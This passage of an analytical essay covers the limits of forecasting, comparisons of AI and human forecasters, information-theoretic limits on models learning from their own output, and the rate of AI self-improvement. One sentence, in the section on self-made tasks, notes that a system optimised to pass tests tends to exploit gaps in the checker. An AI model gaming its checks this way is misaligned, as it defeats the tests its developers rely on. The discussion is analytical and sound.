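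Sotala reports that the superforecasters were also more accurate 300 days ahead than other participants were 100 days ahead. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, citing the 2015 paper, gives a larger gap of 300 days against 60. Both figures could be right, because the second comparison covers only one part of accuracy, which is how well forecasters separated events that would happen from those that would not.

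### Why the two findings are compatible

Tetlock's early study measured how well typical experts forecast events, often several years ahead, while the IARPA tournament measured how well the best forecasters could do under good conditions, mostly months ahead. The tournament forecasters practised on hundreds of questions and soon found out how they had turned out. A person can be poor at predicting who will govern a country in 2036 and still be good at judging whether its present government will last until the summer.

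Kahneman and Klein drew a more pessimistic conclusion from the early study. They call a domain *high-validity* if it has the stable links between cues and outcomes that expert intuition depends on. They consider medicine and firefighting fairly high in validity. They argue that long-term political forecasting and predicting the prices of individual shares have almost no validity, so nobody can develop real skill at either.

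Their argument for this is a thought experiment. If the three fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, the twentieth century would have gone very differently, but nobody could have known how. This is the problem of small differences in the starting state again. The thought experiment is a good argument that the detailed course of a century is unpredictable, but it doesn't show that everything about politics is unpredictable after five years. Experts' failure to beat newspaper readers doesn't show this either, because both groups may have missed cues that existed.

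The tournament suggests that how well cues predict events depends on both the question and the time span. Polls, troop movements and the record of similar cases help forecast politics over the next few months, but most of them don't help with forecasts ten years ahead.

### Predicting how children's lives turn out

Wars and elections are hard to learn from because they are rare and differ from one another. Researchers can observe thousands of ordinary families, which might make their lives easier to predict. Matthew Salganik and colleagues tested this in the Fragile Families Challenge and published the results in *Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration* (2020).

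They used a long-running study of children born in large American cities around the year 2000. Interviewers had visited the families when the child was born and at ages one, three, five and nine, and had recorded 12,942 variables about 4,242 families. The task was to predict six outcomes at age fifteen:

- the child's school grades
- the child's "grit", or persistence
- whether the family had suffered material hardship
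- whether it had been evicted
- whether the child's main carer had lost a job
- whether the carer had taken part in job training

One hundred and sixty teams submitted predictions. The organisers gave them the age-fifteen outcomes for half the families and scored their predictions on other families, whose outcomes the organisers had withheld.

The measure was R², the share of squared error that a prediction removes compared with predicting the average for every family. An R² of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than the average. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Because R² uses squared errors, a score of 0.2 means the typical error was only about 11% smaller than with the average as the prediction.

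The organisers also made a simple model with four variables: the mother's education, marital status and race at the child's birth, and one measure from age nine that was closely related to the outcome. Even with thousands more variables and the best machine learning methods of the time, the best of the 160 entries beat this model only slightly.

Ian Lundberg, Salganik and others then interviewed 40 of the families in depth. In *The Origins of Unpredictability in Life Outcome Prediction Tasks* (2024), they divide the errors into two parts. *Learning error* arises because the algorithm had too few families to learn from or was badly suited to the task. The remaining error would persist even if an algorithm made the best possible use of the survey. Something important may have happened to the family after the child was nine, or the survey may have left out an important question or recorded an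 answer poorly.

Much of this second part is irreducible only for a forecaster limited to the survey. Better questions would remove some of it, but a survey at age nine can't record a death in the family at age twelve. Forty interviews can reveal the kinds of causes at work, but not how large each one is.

In a later project with far more data, Germans Savcisens and colleagues trained a transformer on Danish national registers covering about six million people, treating each life as a sequence of events such as jobs, moves and diagnoses. *Using Sequences of Life-Events to Predict Human Lives* (2023) reports that the model predicted which people aged 35 to 65 would die within four years. In a test group where half had died, it was right about 78% of the time, roughly 11% better than the best alternative. Death in middle age often follows an illness that the registers record, so this result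 doesn't show whether modern models could predict evictions or school grades much better.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change society gradually, as electricity did. Part of their argument is that people are already close to the limit of performance in many tasks, where most of the remaining error is irreducible. Chess is different because people play far below the best possible level, so computers could surpass them by a wide margin. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if those people work in teams and use simple automated tools.

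This is unusually easy to test, and three recent comparisons bear on it. All three ask about events that have not yet happened, so no AI system can have seen the answers in its training data. They differ in other ways:

| | ForecastBench | FutureEval, spring 2026 | Metaculus Cup, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | generated from data series (share prices, conflict deaths), or taken from prediction markets and similar sites | politics, economics, science, sport and other news | a wide range of news events |
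| Number | 521 data questions and 57 market questions for the people, later and different ones for AI | the same 99 for both sides | about 50 |
| Time span | AI systems enter the ranking after 50 days | up to about four months | about four months |
| Human side | superforecasters in mid-2024 | a team of ten professional forecasters | anyone who enters |
| Crowd forecasts | AI systems can use market prices | AI systems could not see the professionals' forecasts | Metaculus usually reveals them after a while |

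ForecastBench is an ongoing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. In October 2025, the superforecasters were still clearly ahead in its ranking. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025) reports Brier scores, adjusted for question difficulty, of 0.081 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best language model at that time (both on the scale from 0 to 1).

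By July 2026, AI systems had almost caught up with superforecasters. The median superforecast still ranked first overall, with 69.3 points on a scale where 100 is perfect and 50 is an uninformed guess, according to *AI reaches human superforecaster range*, a blog post by the company Lightning Rod. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The leading system, from the start-up Cassi AI, splits each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models. If it were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, they would still lead by at least this much 41% of the time by chance.

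Cassi's system was the first named system to rank above the median superforecast on market questions. Such questions often concern one-off events that require judgement, while the data questions favour a system that can look up a lot of history quickly. The institute considers the results more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

### Objections to ForecastBench

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer, has repeatedly criticised the comparison. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human scores come from a single round in 2024, when the superforecasters worked mostly alone and seldom updated their forecasts. Teamwork and updating were a large part of why they did well in the IARPA tournament. According to *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026), also from Good Judgment, they had to answer a great many questions in very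 little time. These objections are fair, and the institute plans a new round with superforecasters in autumn 2026.

Another criticism is that AI systems may just copy market prices, which can produce accurate forecasts without any foresight. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown.

The scoring limits what a system can gain by copying market prices. As *The copier line* explains, ForecastBench sets the difficulty of a market question by the squared error of the market price, so a system that copied the price would get an adjusted score of zero. The superforecasters scored −0.0173, meaning that they beat the price by that much on average. Any system that ranks above them on market questions has to beat the price by more, which it can't do by copying. But the superforecasters' score comes from only 57 market questions, and it counts for as much in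 the overall ranking as their score on 521 data questions.

Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test that compared an AI system's forecasts of US Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions since November 2024 with the market's. The AI did about as well as the market, and it referred heavily to market prices in its written explanations. Good Judgment says Superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. The Federal Reserve makes only about eight such decisions a year, so the sample is small, and it covers one narrow field.

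### Professionals against bots on the same questions

The forecasting website Metaculus runs a fairer test, called FutureEval. In spring 2026, 173 AI programs, or bots, competed in it. Outside developers ran 111 of them, and Metaculus ran the rest. *FutureEval Spring Results* (2026) compares the ten best bots with ten professional forecasters on 99 questions. Metaculus had picked the bots by their scores on a separate set of questions, so a lucky run on the 99 could not get a bot onto the team. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it, while the bots forecast in the last hour and a half.

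For each question Metaculus combined each side's forecasts, usually by taking the median, and calculated

100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened / professionals' probability for what happened)

If the bots had given 60% to the true outcome and the professionals 75%, the bots would score −22.3. Averaged over all questions, the bots' results have been:

| Season | Bots' average score | Probability on the true outcome, compared with the professionals |
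|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | 11% lower |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | 9% lower |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | 16% lower |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 | 18% lower |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1% lower |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% lower |

Wilson (2026) gives the summer figure in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* and reports that the remaining gap is far too small to distinguish from chance. For the spring, the 95% confidence interval runs from −4.87 to 2.37, so the bots may have been up to about 5% behind or 2% ahead. Good Judgment wrote in July that the professionals had won all of Metaculus's contests "by a large margin", but the spring results do not fit that description.

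The best individual forecasters are still human. Four of the ten professionals outscored every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

### The Metaculus Cup

In September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times. Jeffrey Liang of Texas built the winning system alone, and he says he spent less than 150 hours on it and about $2,000 on data and computing power.

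The result is less decisive than it sounds because the people who enter are not necessarily the best in the world, and a Cup has only about fifty questions, as Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* notes. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters* (2025) cites a calculation that a forecaster whose predictions are 6.5% worse than a perfect forecaster's because of random noise would still win a fifty-question tournament between the two 24% of the time. With hundreds of entrants, the winner will almost certainly have been lucky as well as good.

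Luck is less likely to explain why several AI systems finished near the top in successive Cups. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the start-up Preseen, mentions that Preseen's system had already come third in the spring. He too treats the Cup more as an exhibition than as a strict contest between people and machines.

### Has the prediction failed?

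Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far. No test has found AI systems meaningfully ahead of a team of trained people, and the FutureEval comparison, which comes closest to the prediction's conditions, is a draw. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* claims that AI forecasters now "equal or beat top human performance", but there is good evidence only for "equal".

Their explanation for the prediction has weaker support. If people are close to the limit of what anyone can predict, AI scores should level off at about the human level. Two seasons near parity are too few to tell whether scores are levelling off or the bots will overtake people. The comparison will also get harder, because professional forecasters now use AI for their own research. AI forecasting would still matter even if bots only ever matched people. Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from superforecasters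 can take a week and cost more than $10,000, while the start-up FutureSearch charges a few dollars and needs ten minutes. A firm could afford to forecast the results of hundreds of small decisions that it now makes by guesswork.

### Separating the forecaster's error from the world's uncertainty

Suppose the best possible forecast from the available information is q, and a forecaster says p. Her expected Brier score, on the scale from 0 to 1, is

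q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first term is irreducible uncertainty, and the second is her own error. If the best forecast is 70% and she says 80%, the terms are 0.21 and 0.01. Her forecast is close to the best possible, but her score is only a little better than that of someone who always says 50%. Since nobody can observe q, we can't tell from the score alone how much of it comes from her error.

More computing power can reduce only the second term, so if extra compute improves a forecast, some of the original error was the forecaster's. Metaculus ran standard and longer-reasoning versions of eight models, and the longer-reasoning version did better every time. When GPT-5.1 reasoned for longer, it put roughly 7% more probability on the actual outcomes. However, these single bots were well behind the best teams, so their room for improvement doesn't show that the best teams could also improve.

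Extra information can reduce both terms, because it changes what the best possible forecast is. In the Fragile Families Challenge, going from four variables to thousands hardly improved predictions, which suggests that the survey contained little more useful information. Metaculus tried eleven ways of gathering news for the same language model, DeepSeek-R1, and found no clear difference in performance between most of them. Both results concern information that was easy to get. Other systems have used less accessible sources. The start-up Mantic gives its system specialised data from behind paywalls, and a Preseen agent read election results in Amharic to answer one question. If such sources help a lot, part of the uncertainty that now looks irreducible could be removed with more money or effort.

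Agreement among strong forecasters is weaker evidence than it seems. In the Fragile Families Challenge, even the two most different entries were closer to each other than the best entry was to the truth. The teams made much the same errors about the same families, whatever method they used. Their predictions may have been as accurate as the data allowed, but the teams may also have shared a blind spot. The same goes for AI forecasters. The ten best bots whose makers answered Metaculus's survey about the spring tournament all used recent versions of OpenAI's GPT-5, so it would be no surprise if they agreed.

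If two equally accurate forecasters regularly disagree, neither has reached the limit of what their combined information allows, because averaging their forecasts would give a better score. When they give probabilities a and b, the Brier score of the average forecast is better than the average of their two scores by (a − b)²/4, which is 0.01 for forecasts of 60% and 80%. In spring 2026 the professionals did better than the bots on 64% of questions, but the two groups' average scores were nearly equal because the bots won some of the other questions by larger margins. Their forecasts differed, so combining them would probably have beaten both groups.

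The fall in skill over time is the least tested. Superforecasters saw about three times as far ahead as other participants, so events can be predicted further ahead than ordinary participants managed. But everyone's accuracy fell the further ahead they forecast, and nobody has repeated Tetlock's five-year test with superforecasters and modern AI systems on the same questions. The AI results above cover a few months at most. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at Mantic, believes that people still forecast better than AI over periods of years, but competent AI forecasters are too new for anyone to have checked.

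### Forecasting the results of an action

Nearly all these tests measure skill at predicting what will happen. A system choosing an action needs to predict what will happen *if* it takes that action, and skill at the first task may not carry over to the second.

Conditional questions ask, for example, how the chance of a stock market crash would change if the Democrats won the next election. Astral Codex Ten reports that AI systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Researchers at the institute think the systems have since improved but are probably still behind the best people.

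Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose a forecaster correctly expects hospitals that buy a certain machine to have more deaths, because those hospitals treat the sickest patients. A manager who refuses to buy the machine because of this forecast has mistaken a correlation for an effect of the machine. Causal forecasts are also harder to score, because the manager either buys the machine or doesn't, and nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. Forecasters who learn from scored questions therefore get far less feedback on causal forecasts than on the kind that tournaments measure.

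## What a system can learn without new data

An AI system that seldom finds out how its causal forecasts turned out has few chances to learn from them, but it could still reanalyze the data it already has, using more computation or a better method. If that works well enough, its foresight can improve as fast as its computing power allows. Otherwise, it has to wait for new observations.

### Benthall's four factors

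Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, argued that a machine cannot get much better at prediction just by modifying itself. He treats prediction as Bayesian inference, in which a predictor gives each hypothesis a probability and adjusts it after every observation:

P(H|D) = P(D|H) × P(H) / P(D)

P(H) is the *prior*, the probability of hypothesis H before the data D arrive. P(D|H) is the probability of the data if H is true, and P(D) is the average of that probability over all hypotheses, weighted by their priors. Suppose a dispatcher thinks there is a 30% chance that a new driver is unreliable. Unreliable drivers are late on 60% of days, and reliable ones on 20%. If the driver is late on his first day, the chance that he is unreliable rises to (0.6 × 0.3) / (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7), or 56%.

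Benthall lists four things a predictor could improve and asks how high the *recalcitrance* of each is. Recalcitrance is Bostrom's term for how hard it is to make a system more intelligent.

| Factor | Limit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the calculation | a perfect update | no system can calculate the formula more accurately than perfectly |
| Speed | the hardware | a better algorithm cannot exceed the machine's top speed |
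| Prior | unalterable | the prior is whatever the predictor did not learn from data, so it has no intelligent way to change it |
| Data | none known | the predictor has to interact with the world to get more, so the difficulty depends on the world |

More data does not always improve a system's judgment. If customers call only when a parcel is late, a dispatcher who learns from their calls will think worse of the driver after each one, even if he calculates correctly.

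Benthall concludes that a system would mainly need faster hardware and better data, and that people who worry about AI should turn their attention to who stores data and who can access it. He concedes that his argument does not conclusively rule out an intelligence explosion.

The argument shows that accuracy and speed have limits, but not that any system is near them. Sotala found the same gap in Lawrence's argument. A perfect update has to consider every hypothesis, and if the hypotheses differ in only fifty yes-or-no features, there are about 10^15 of them. Real systems therefore approximate, and nobody knows how much accuracy they lose. A better algorithm can also greatly reduce the computation needed, which makes a system faster on the same hardware, as Song and Grochow's did.

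The claim about the prior is true by definition for an ideal Bayesian. A real system's closest equivalent to a prior is the design of its network and training procedure, and the system can compare designs by hiding part of its data and testing which design predicts that part best. The choice can matter a great deal, as it did for Guo and Liu's networks. Benthall could answer that choosing a design this way is learning from data, so the prior over all possible designs hasn't changed. But then the improvement counts as a more accurate calculation, and we still don't know how much more accurate the calculation could become.

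His point about data is stronger. A predictor that only modifies itself can't find out what it has not observed, and information theory makes this claim precise.

### The data processing inequality

Suppose a lost parcel is in one of eight warehouses, all equally likely. Finding it takes three yes-or-no answers, so the dispatcher lacks three bits of information. A note from the driver narrows the search to two warehouses, which supplies two of the three bits. The dispatcher can translate the note, summarise it or run it through a computer, but none of these will give him the third bit. If he tosses a coin to choose between the two warehouses, he will be wrong half the time.

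The general rule is called the *data processing inequality*. Let X be the fact of interest, D the data, and Z anything that someone computes from D. The *mutual information* I(X;D) is the number of bits that D reveals about X on average. If Z depends on X only through D, then

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;D)

Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, give a short proof, which counts the information in D and Z together in two ways:

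I(X;D) + I(X;Z|D) = I(X;Z) + I(X;D|Z)

Z adds nothing about X for someone who already knows D, so I(X;Z|D) is zero. The chain rule then gives I(X;D) = I(X;Z) + I(X;D|Z). The last term can't be negative, so I(X;Z) can't be larger than I(X;D).

If a language model writes the text its successor trains on, the successor depends on the world only through its predecessor, so information about the world can't grow from one model to the next. Li and colleagues call such a loop *information-closed*.

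They saw one go wrong in their own work. They had a model judge whether answers met a user's requirements, which it had to guess from the conversation, and then trained it repeatedly on its own verdicts. The judge accepted fewer answers after each round and in the end rejected nearly all of them, although the answers had not changed. Its criticisms looked reasonable in every single round. (This is a brief account of unfinished work, without figures.)

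### Models that learn from their own output

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, reach a similar conclusion from the training objective. If a successor R learns to predict text written by a model Q, its average error is

H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

H(Q) is the unpredictability of Q's text, and training R does not change it. D(Q‖R) measures how far R's probabilities are from Q's, and it is zero only when the two are identical. An exact copy of Q is therefore the best possible successor under this objective, which does not reward R for improving on Q.

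In practice, a model trained on another model's answers tends to be worse than the original, because rare answers drop out of the sample. If each new model adopts the answer frequencies in N samples from the previous one, diversity, measured as the chance that two random answers differ, falls on average by a fraction 1/N per generation. With 100 samples per generation, about 37% of the original diversity remains after 100 generations.

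Outside data can prevent this, and a small amount may be enough. In a simple model that Zenil and colleagues analyse, each generation mixes a share of correct outside data with the previous generation's output. If the shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, only 1% of the original error remains after 99 rounds, even though the shares shrink towards zero. If they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, about half the error remains permanently. The error disappears if the sum of the shares grows without limit. Real training does not average probabilities this simply, but the result shows that the proportion of synthetic data in a single round is a poor guide to whether a loop will degrade.

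Zenil and colleagues claim in their subtitle that self-improvement and the singularity are not near without "symbolic model synthesis", meaning the construction and testing of explicit programs, equations or causal models. However, they accept that a neural network that does this counts, and that leading developers already build such systems. They have shown only that copying alone gives a model no direction in which to improve.

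Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, followed a loop of this kind for fifteen rounds. They used Qwen3-4B-Base, a small language model, in two roles. A "questioner" made up mathematics problems, and a "solver" answered each one several times and treated its most common answer as correct. The results on problems from outside the loop were:

| Round | Solved in one attempt | Solved in at least one of eight attempts | Different correct solutions per problem |
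|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.6% | 73.8% | 2.7 |
| 4 | 43.0% | 75.4% | 2.6 |
| 8 | 38.3% | 68.6% | 2.1 |
| 15 | 28.9% | 55.6% | 1.4 |

The early rise is compatible with the data processing inequality, because accuracy can rise without new information. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and scatters its other answers widely, a majority vote will find the right one. Training on the vote makes the model give that answer more often at the first attempt. Once it does, further voting improves the model little, and repeated training on its own answers narrows its range of solutions.

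To detect this point, Wang and colleagues train a second, much smaller language model on each round's questions and answers. They then measure how much harder the next round's questions and answers are for that model to predict, and call the difference the *learnable information gain*. It fell to zero in round three, one round before accuracy peaked. Across the six training methods they followed, accuracy averaged 46.3% when training stopped at this warning and 39.0% when it continued to the end. The measure detects anything new, including new kinds of mistakes, because these are also hard to predict. It worked as a warning here because the loop stopped producing new material.

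### What counts as an outside signal

Many systems that learn mostly from their own output do improve. Li and colleagues explain this by an *external signal*, which they define as anything that affects which outputs the system keeps or reinforces, and that the model's current outputs do not determine by themselves. A proof checker, a test suite, a simulated environment and a fixed set of marking criteria can all qualify. If S is the signal, the information in the next model has a higher limit:

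I(X; next model) ≤ I(X; present model) + I(X; S | present model)

The last term is the information the signal adds about the task beyond what the model already contains. If the judge changes along with the model it evaluates, it soon stops adding any.

Zenil and colleagues make a similar distinction. A chess program can produce all its own training games because the rules still determine who won. A program that rewrites code can learn from how fast the code runs. In such cases, the share of human-written training material can approach zero. A large collection of real text, however, may add little if it repeats what the model has already learned.

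The explanation has trouble accounting for proof checkers, even though they are among its best examples. A checker is a fixed program that applies known rules of logic. If the model's training data already contains those rules, every verdict follows from the data. The checker then adds no information in the sense of the inequality, yet training with it still helps a great deal.

An example from Zenil and colleagues, adapted here to the lost parcel, suggests an answer. A list of eight warehouses with a tick beside the right one contains all three bits. Someone who has time to read only four lines has an even chance of finding the tick and gaining all three. If she doesn't find it, she still has four warehouses to search and has gained one bit, so her average gain is two bits. With more time, she could get more information from the same list. In the same way, a system can gain from computation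 without new data whenever it has not yet worked out everything its data imply.

### Information for an observer with limited compute

The data processing inequality applies to an observer with unlimited computing power, who has already drawn every possible conclusion from the data. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures of information for observers with limited computing power.

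Imagine sending some data to a colleague in as few bits as possible, using a message in two parts. The first part is a program P that gives a probability for every possible version of the data and runs within a time limit T. The second part picks out the actual data. If the program gave them a probability p, this takes about log₂(1/p) bits, so data that the program expected need few bits. The best program is the one with the smallest total,

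length of P + average of log₂(1/P(X))

where X is the data. The length of this best program is the *epiplexity* of the data, the amount of structure that an observer with this time limit can learn from them. The average length of the second part is the *time-bounded entropy*, the part that stays unpredictable to the observer.

For a million digits that alternate between 0 and 1, epiplexity and time-bounded entropy are both close to zero. For a million coin tosses, the best program just gives every sequence the same probability, so the epiplexity is still close to zero. The time-bounded entropy, however, is about a million bits. English text has much more epiplexity than either, because a program needs to contain a lot of grammar and knowledge to predict it well.

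Both measures can increase when a fixed program processes some data. The clearest proof of this uses a *pseudorandom generator*, a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string that no fast program can reliably tell from coin tosses. ("Fast" means that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length.) Take a seed of 128 bits and a string of n = 1,000,000 bits. An observer with unlimited compute could try every seed, so for that observer the string contains only 128 bits of information. For a fast observer, Finzi and colleagues prove that

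n − 2 − nε < time-bounded entropy ≤ n + c

where c is a small constant and ε is the tiny advantage that a fast program may have in telling the string from coin tosses. The string therefore contains almost a million bits for this observer. The reason is that a fast program that could describe such strings in many fewer bits would also be able to tell them from coin tosses, which nothing can compress. (Strictly, the theorem describes what happens as seeds get longer, so the figures are only an illustration.)

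This is a limited result about learning, because the string's epiplexity is at most c + nε, so a fast observer can learn almost nothing from it. The theorem also assumes that pseudorandom generators exist, which modern cryptography relies on but nobody has proved. The corresponding theorem for useful structure is far weaker. It shows that the epiplexity of some data grows at least as fast as the logarithm of their length, which is much slower than the growth measured in natural data.

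### Structure in cellular automata

Most of the evidence that computation creates something worth learning comes from experiments. Finzi and colleagues trained transformers on elementary cellular automata 64 cells wide. Given one row, each network was trained to predict the row 48 steps later.

- Under Rule 15, each cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's state. After 48 steps the row has merely moved 48 places. The networks learned this quickly, and both measures were low.
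- Under Rule 30, the networks made no progress. Time-bounded entropy was as high as it could be, and epiplexity was negligible.
- Under Rule 54, a cell changes state if at least one neighbour is live. This produces patterns that travel and collide. The networks kept improving as they trained, and epiplexity was high.

Three programs of almost the same length, run for the same number of steps, produced a trivial shift, apparent noise, and a mixture of noise and learnable structure. These values are estimates because Finzi and colleagues can't search all possible programs. Instead, they infer the amount of structure from how the networks train. A different kind of network might find a regularity that these missed.

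In another experiment, networks had to predict the result of running Rule 54 for 64 steps. Some had to give the final row directly, while others wrote out every fourth row, sixteen in all. With little compute, the direct networks did better, and their epiplexity rose as compute increased. Past a certain amount of compute, the step-by-step networks suddenly overtook them, and epiplexity dropped. The step-by-step networks had probably learned the simple rule and were running it. A predictor without enough compute to simulate the steps has to learn about travelling patterns and their collisions, so it has to learn more than a predictor that can simulate them.

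### What AlphaZero could and could not learn

The rules of chess fit in a few hundred bytes, and a short program could in principle find perfect play by examining every possible game. For an observer with unlimited compute, chess strategy therefore contains almost no information beyond the rules. AlphaZero could not examine every game, so it relied on a network with tens of millions of parameters. Finzi and colleagues argue that the structure in this network came from the computation itself.

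The rules of chess determine which moves win, but not which opening a particular grandmaster prefers, when she gets tired, or whether she will turn up. AlphaZero could not have learned these things from any amount of self-play. Similarly, a dispatcher's computer can use a road map to find the shortest route through twenty addresses, but not to find out that a bridge closed this morning.

Even when a fact follows from the rules, a system learns it only if it does the computation that reveals it. KataGo's self-play never produced the rings of stones that later defeated it, although the rules of Go already determined who should win from those positions.

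Reordering the same data can also change what a system learns from it. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on the same set of online chess games in two formats, with the final position either after the moves or before them. Inferring the moves from the final position is harder than the routine task of working out the position from the moves, and it requires a better grasp of the board. The networks that saw the position first were worse at predicting their training text, but after some further training they were significantly more accurate at assessing who was ahead in a new position. Both groups solved chess puzzles equally well.

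### More compute on the same text

Unlike games and automata, text about the world has no exact rules, so the question is how much more a system can learn from a fixed collection of it. Konwoo Kim and colleagues at Stanford University tested this in *Pre-training under Infinite Compute* (2025), with 200 million tokens (word fragments) of web text and no limit on compute.

Reading the text more times or using a larger network eventually made predictions worse, because the networks memorised the text. Kim and colleagues fixed this by penalising large values in the network about thirty times more strongly than usual. Larger networks then kept predicting better, though the gains shrank as performance approached a limit. Training several networks separately and averaging their predictions improved that limit. The best combination of these methods would need 5.17 times less data than the standard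 method to predict equally well.

That figure is the limit this method approaches as the number and size of the networks grow without bound, so more compute would not raise it further. Kim and colleagues predict a similar gain for larger collections of text, but they tested only collections that are small by current standards. Most of the gain is possible without running a huge model, since a single network one-eighth the size of the combined networks, trained to imitate them, kept 83% of the benefit of averaging.

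Other experiments also found that the gain from reusing data runs out. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), by Muennighoff and colleagues, reported that training on the same text up to four times is almost as useful as training on that much new text, and that by about forty times, more repetition doesn't help. Mihir Prabhudesai and colleagues found in 2025 that diffusion language models, which learn to fill in words in many different orders, keep benefiting from repetition for much longer than ordinary models, which only predict the next word. As with the chess games, training on the same material in different orders seems to help.

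The amount of data still limits how much a system can learn. Finzi and colleagues use published scaling laws to derive how much structure a standard language model can extract from D tokens when compute is unlimited. The amount grows in proportion to D^(1−β), where β is about 0.285 for language, so doubling the text raises the limit by about 64%. By the same scaling law, a fivefold gain in data efficiency removes nearly 40% of the prediction error caused by having too little text.

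Kim and colleagues raised their ceiling without adding text, so the ceiling depends on the learning method as well as the text. Human learning suggests that it could rise much further. Children hear fewer than 100 million words by the age of thirteen, while large language models train on trillions. But children also see, touch and ask questions, and they start with a brain shaped by evolution, so we can't tell from this comparison how much a better algorithm could learn from text alone.

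### Self-made tasks with a checker

A system can produce its own training material where a program can check the answers. AlphaGeometry, which Trieu Trinh and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in 2024, generated its own geometry theorems, proved them by mechanical deduction, and trained a language model on about 100 million of these examples. It used no human proofs and solved 25 of 30 olympiad problems. AlphaProof, another Google DeepMind system, learned by attempting millions of problems whose proofs the Lean language could check. Together with a newer version of AlphaGeometry, it reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

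*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, finds that training on self-generated data works in mathematics and code, where programs can check answers, and degrades where they can't. The reliability of the feedback seems to matter throughout, since systems improve most with formal proof checkers and least when they only assess themselves. Most of the papers were a few months old when surveyed, and companies publish only part of what they do, so the survey is better evidence of the general pattern than of how far the best systems have progressed.

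A checker doesn't guarantee lasting progress. One of the six methods that Wang and colleagues tracked for fifteen rounds was Absolute Zero, in which a language model sets itself programming tasks and a computer runs the code to check the answers. The model's accuracy also rose, levelled off and then declined. They tested only small models, so the decline may come later in larger ones. But a checker can only judge answers to the tasks it is given, so a system that keeps setting itself similar problems will learn little, even if every answer is checked correctly.

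Wang and colleagues also tested their own method for preventing the decline, which gives more weight to novel material and stops when it runs out. The method raised the small model's average score on seven mathematics tests from 42.6% to 53.6%. Adding outside problems of the kind the model was getting wrong raised the score to 55.7%. Most of the improvement therefore came without outside problems, although the base model had already learned from a vast amount of human text.

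Checkers also miss errors. A test suite may accept a program that fails on a case nobody thought of, and a system optimized to pass the tests will tend to find such gaps. Li and colleagues expect training to settle on the simplest pattern that earns the reward, whether or not the developers intended it.

### Does knowledge require interaction?

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard has argued that a machine can gain knowledge only by interacting with the world. Sotala thinks that recorded material can replace much of this interaction. Which view is more accurate depends on the subject.

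Hibbard's claim is hard to defend in mathematics. The axioms determine which proofs are valid, a program can check them, and no observation of the world would change the result. A system may still need people to tell it which theorems are interesting, since a proof checker tests only validity.

*Software* requires interaction, because a system has to run a program to find out whether it works. A test often takes seconds, and the system can run thousands at once, so more compute gives it more experience. But it can't learn from these tests whether customers will find the program useful, or how the program will behave when a million of them log in on the same morning.

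In biology, both of them are partly right. Records can contain discoveries that nobody has noticed. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson read two sets of medical papers that rarely cited each other. One reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, among other effects, and the other that patients with Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, tend to have unusually viscous blood. He suggested that fish oil might help them. Testing the idea still required a clinical trial, and a small one later supported it for some patients.

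AlphaFold also supports Sotala's argument, but only because researchers had already experimented on the proteins. An untried drug still has to be tested, and a faster computer doesn't make cells or patients respond sooner.

*Social behaviour* is the hardest case for recorded material, even though text, registers and surveys describe billions of people. AI forecasters have done well with such records, but the teams in the Fragile Families Challenge did not. Records also leave causes unclear. Zenil and colleagues point out that different mechanisms can produce exactly the same observations and still respond differently to an intervention. Recorded experiments help, but only for interventions that somebody has tried, and people may react differently the second time because they remember the first.

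Better reasoning can reduce how much a system needs to interact with the world. If a thousand explanations fit the data equally well, testing them one at a time could take 999 experiments. A system that designs each experiment to rule out half the remaining explanations needs about ten. It can't use many fewer, because a yes-or-no result provides at most one bit of information, and identifying the right explanation among a thousand takes about ten bits.

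## How fast capability could grow on fixed computing power

Even ten well-chosen experiments take time, and a system that improves itself has to run and learn from a great many. How fast it improves depends on whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder to find. Bostrom expressed this in a short equation:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that the system and its developers put into improving it. Bostrom argued that as the system does more of this work itself, optimisation power rises with its intelligence, so improvement speeds up. As Benthall points out, Bostrom gave no units for these quantities. The equation therefore can't give a date, but it does show which assumption matters most.

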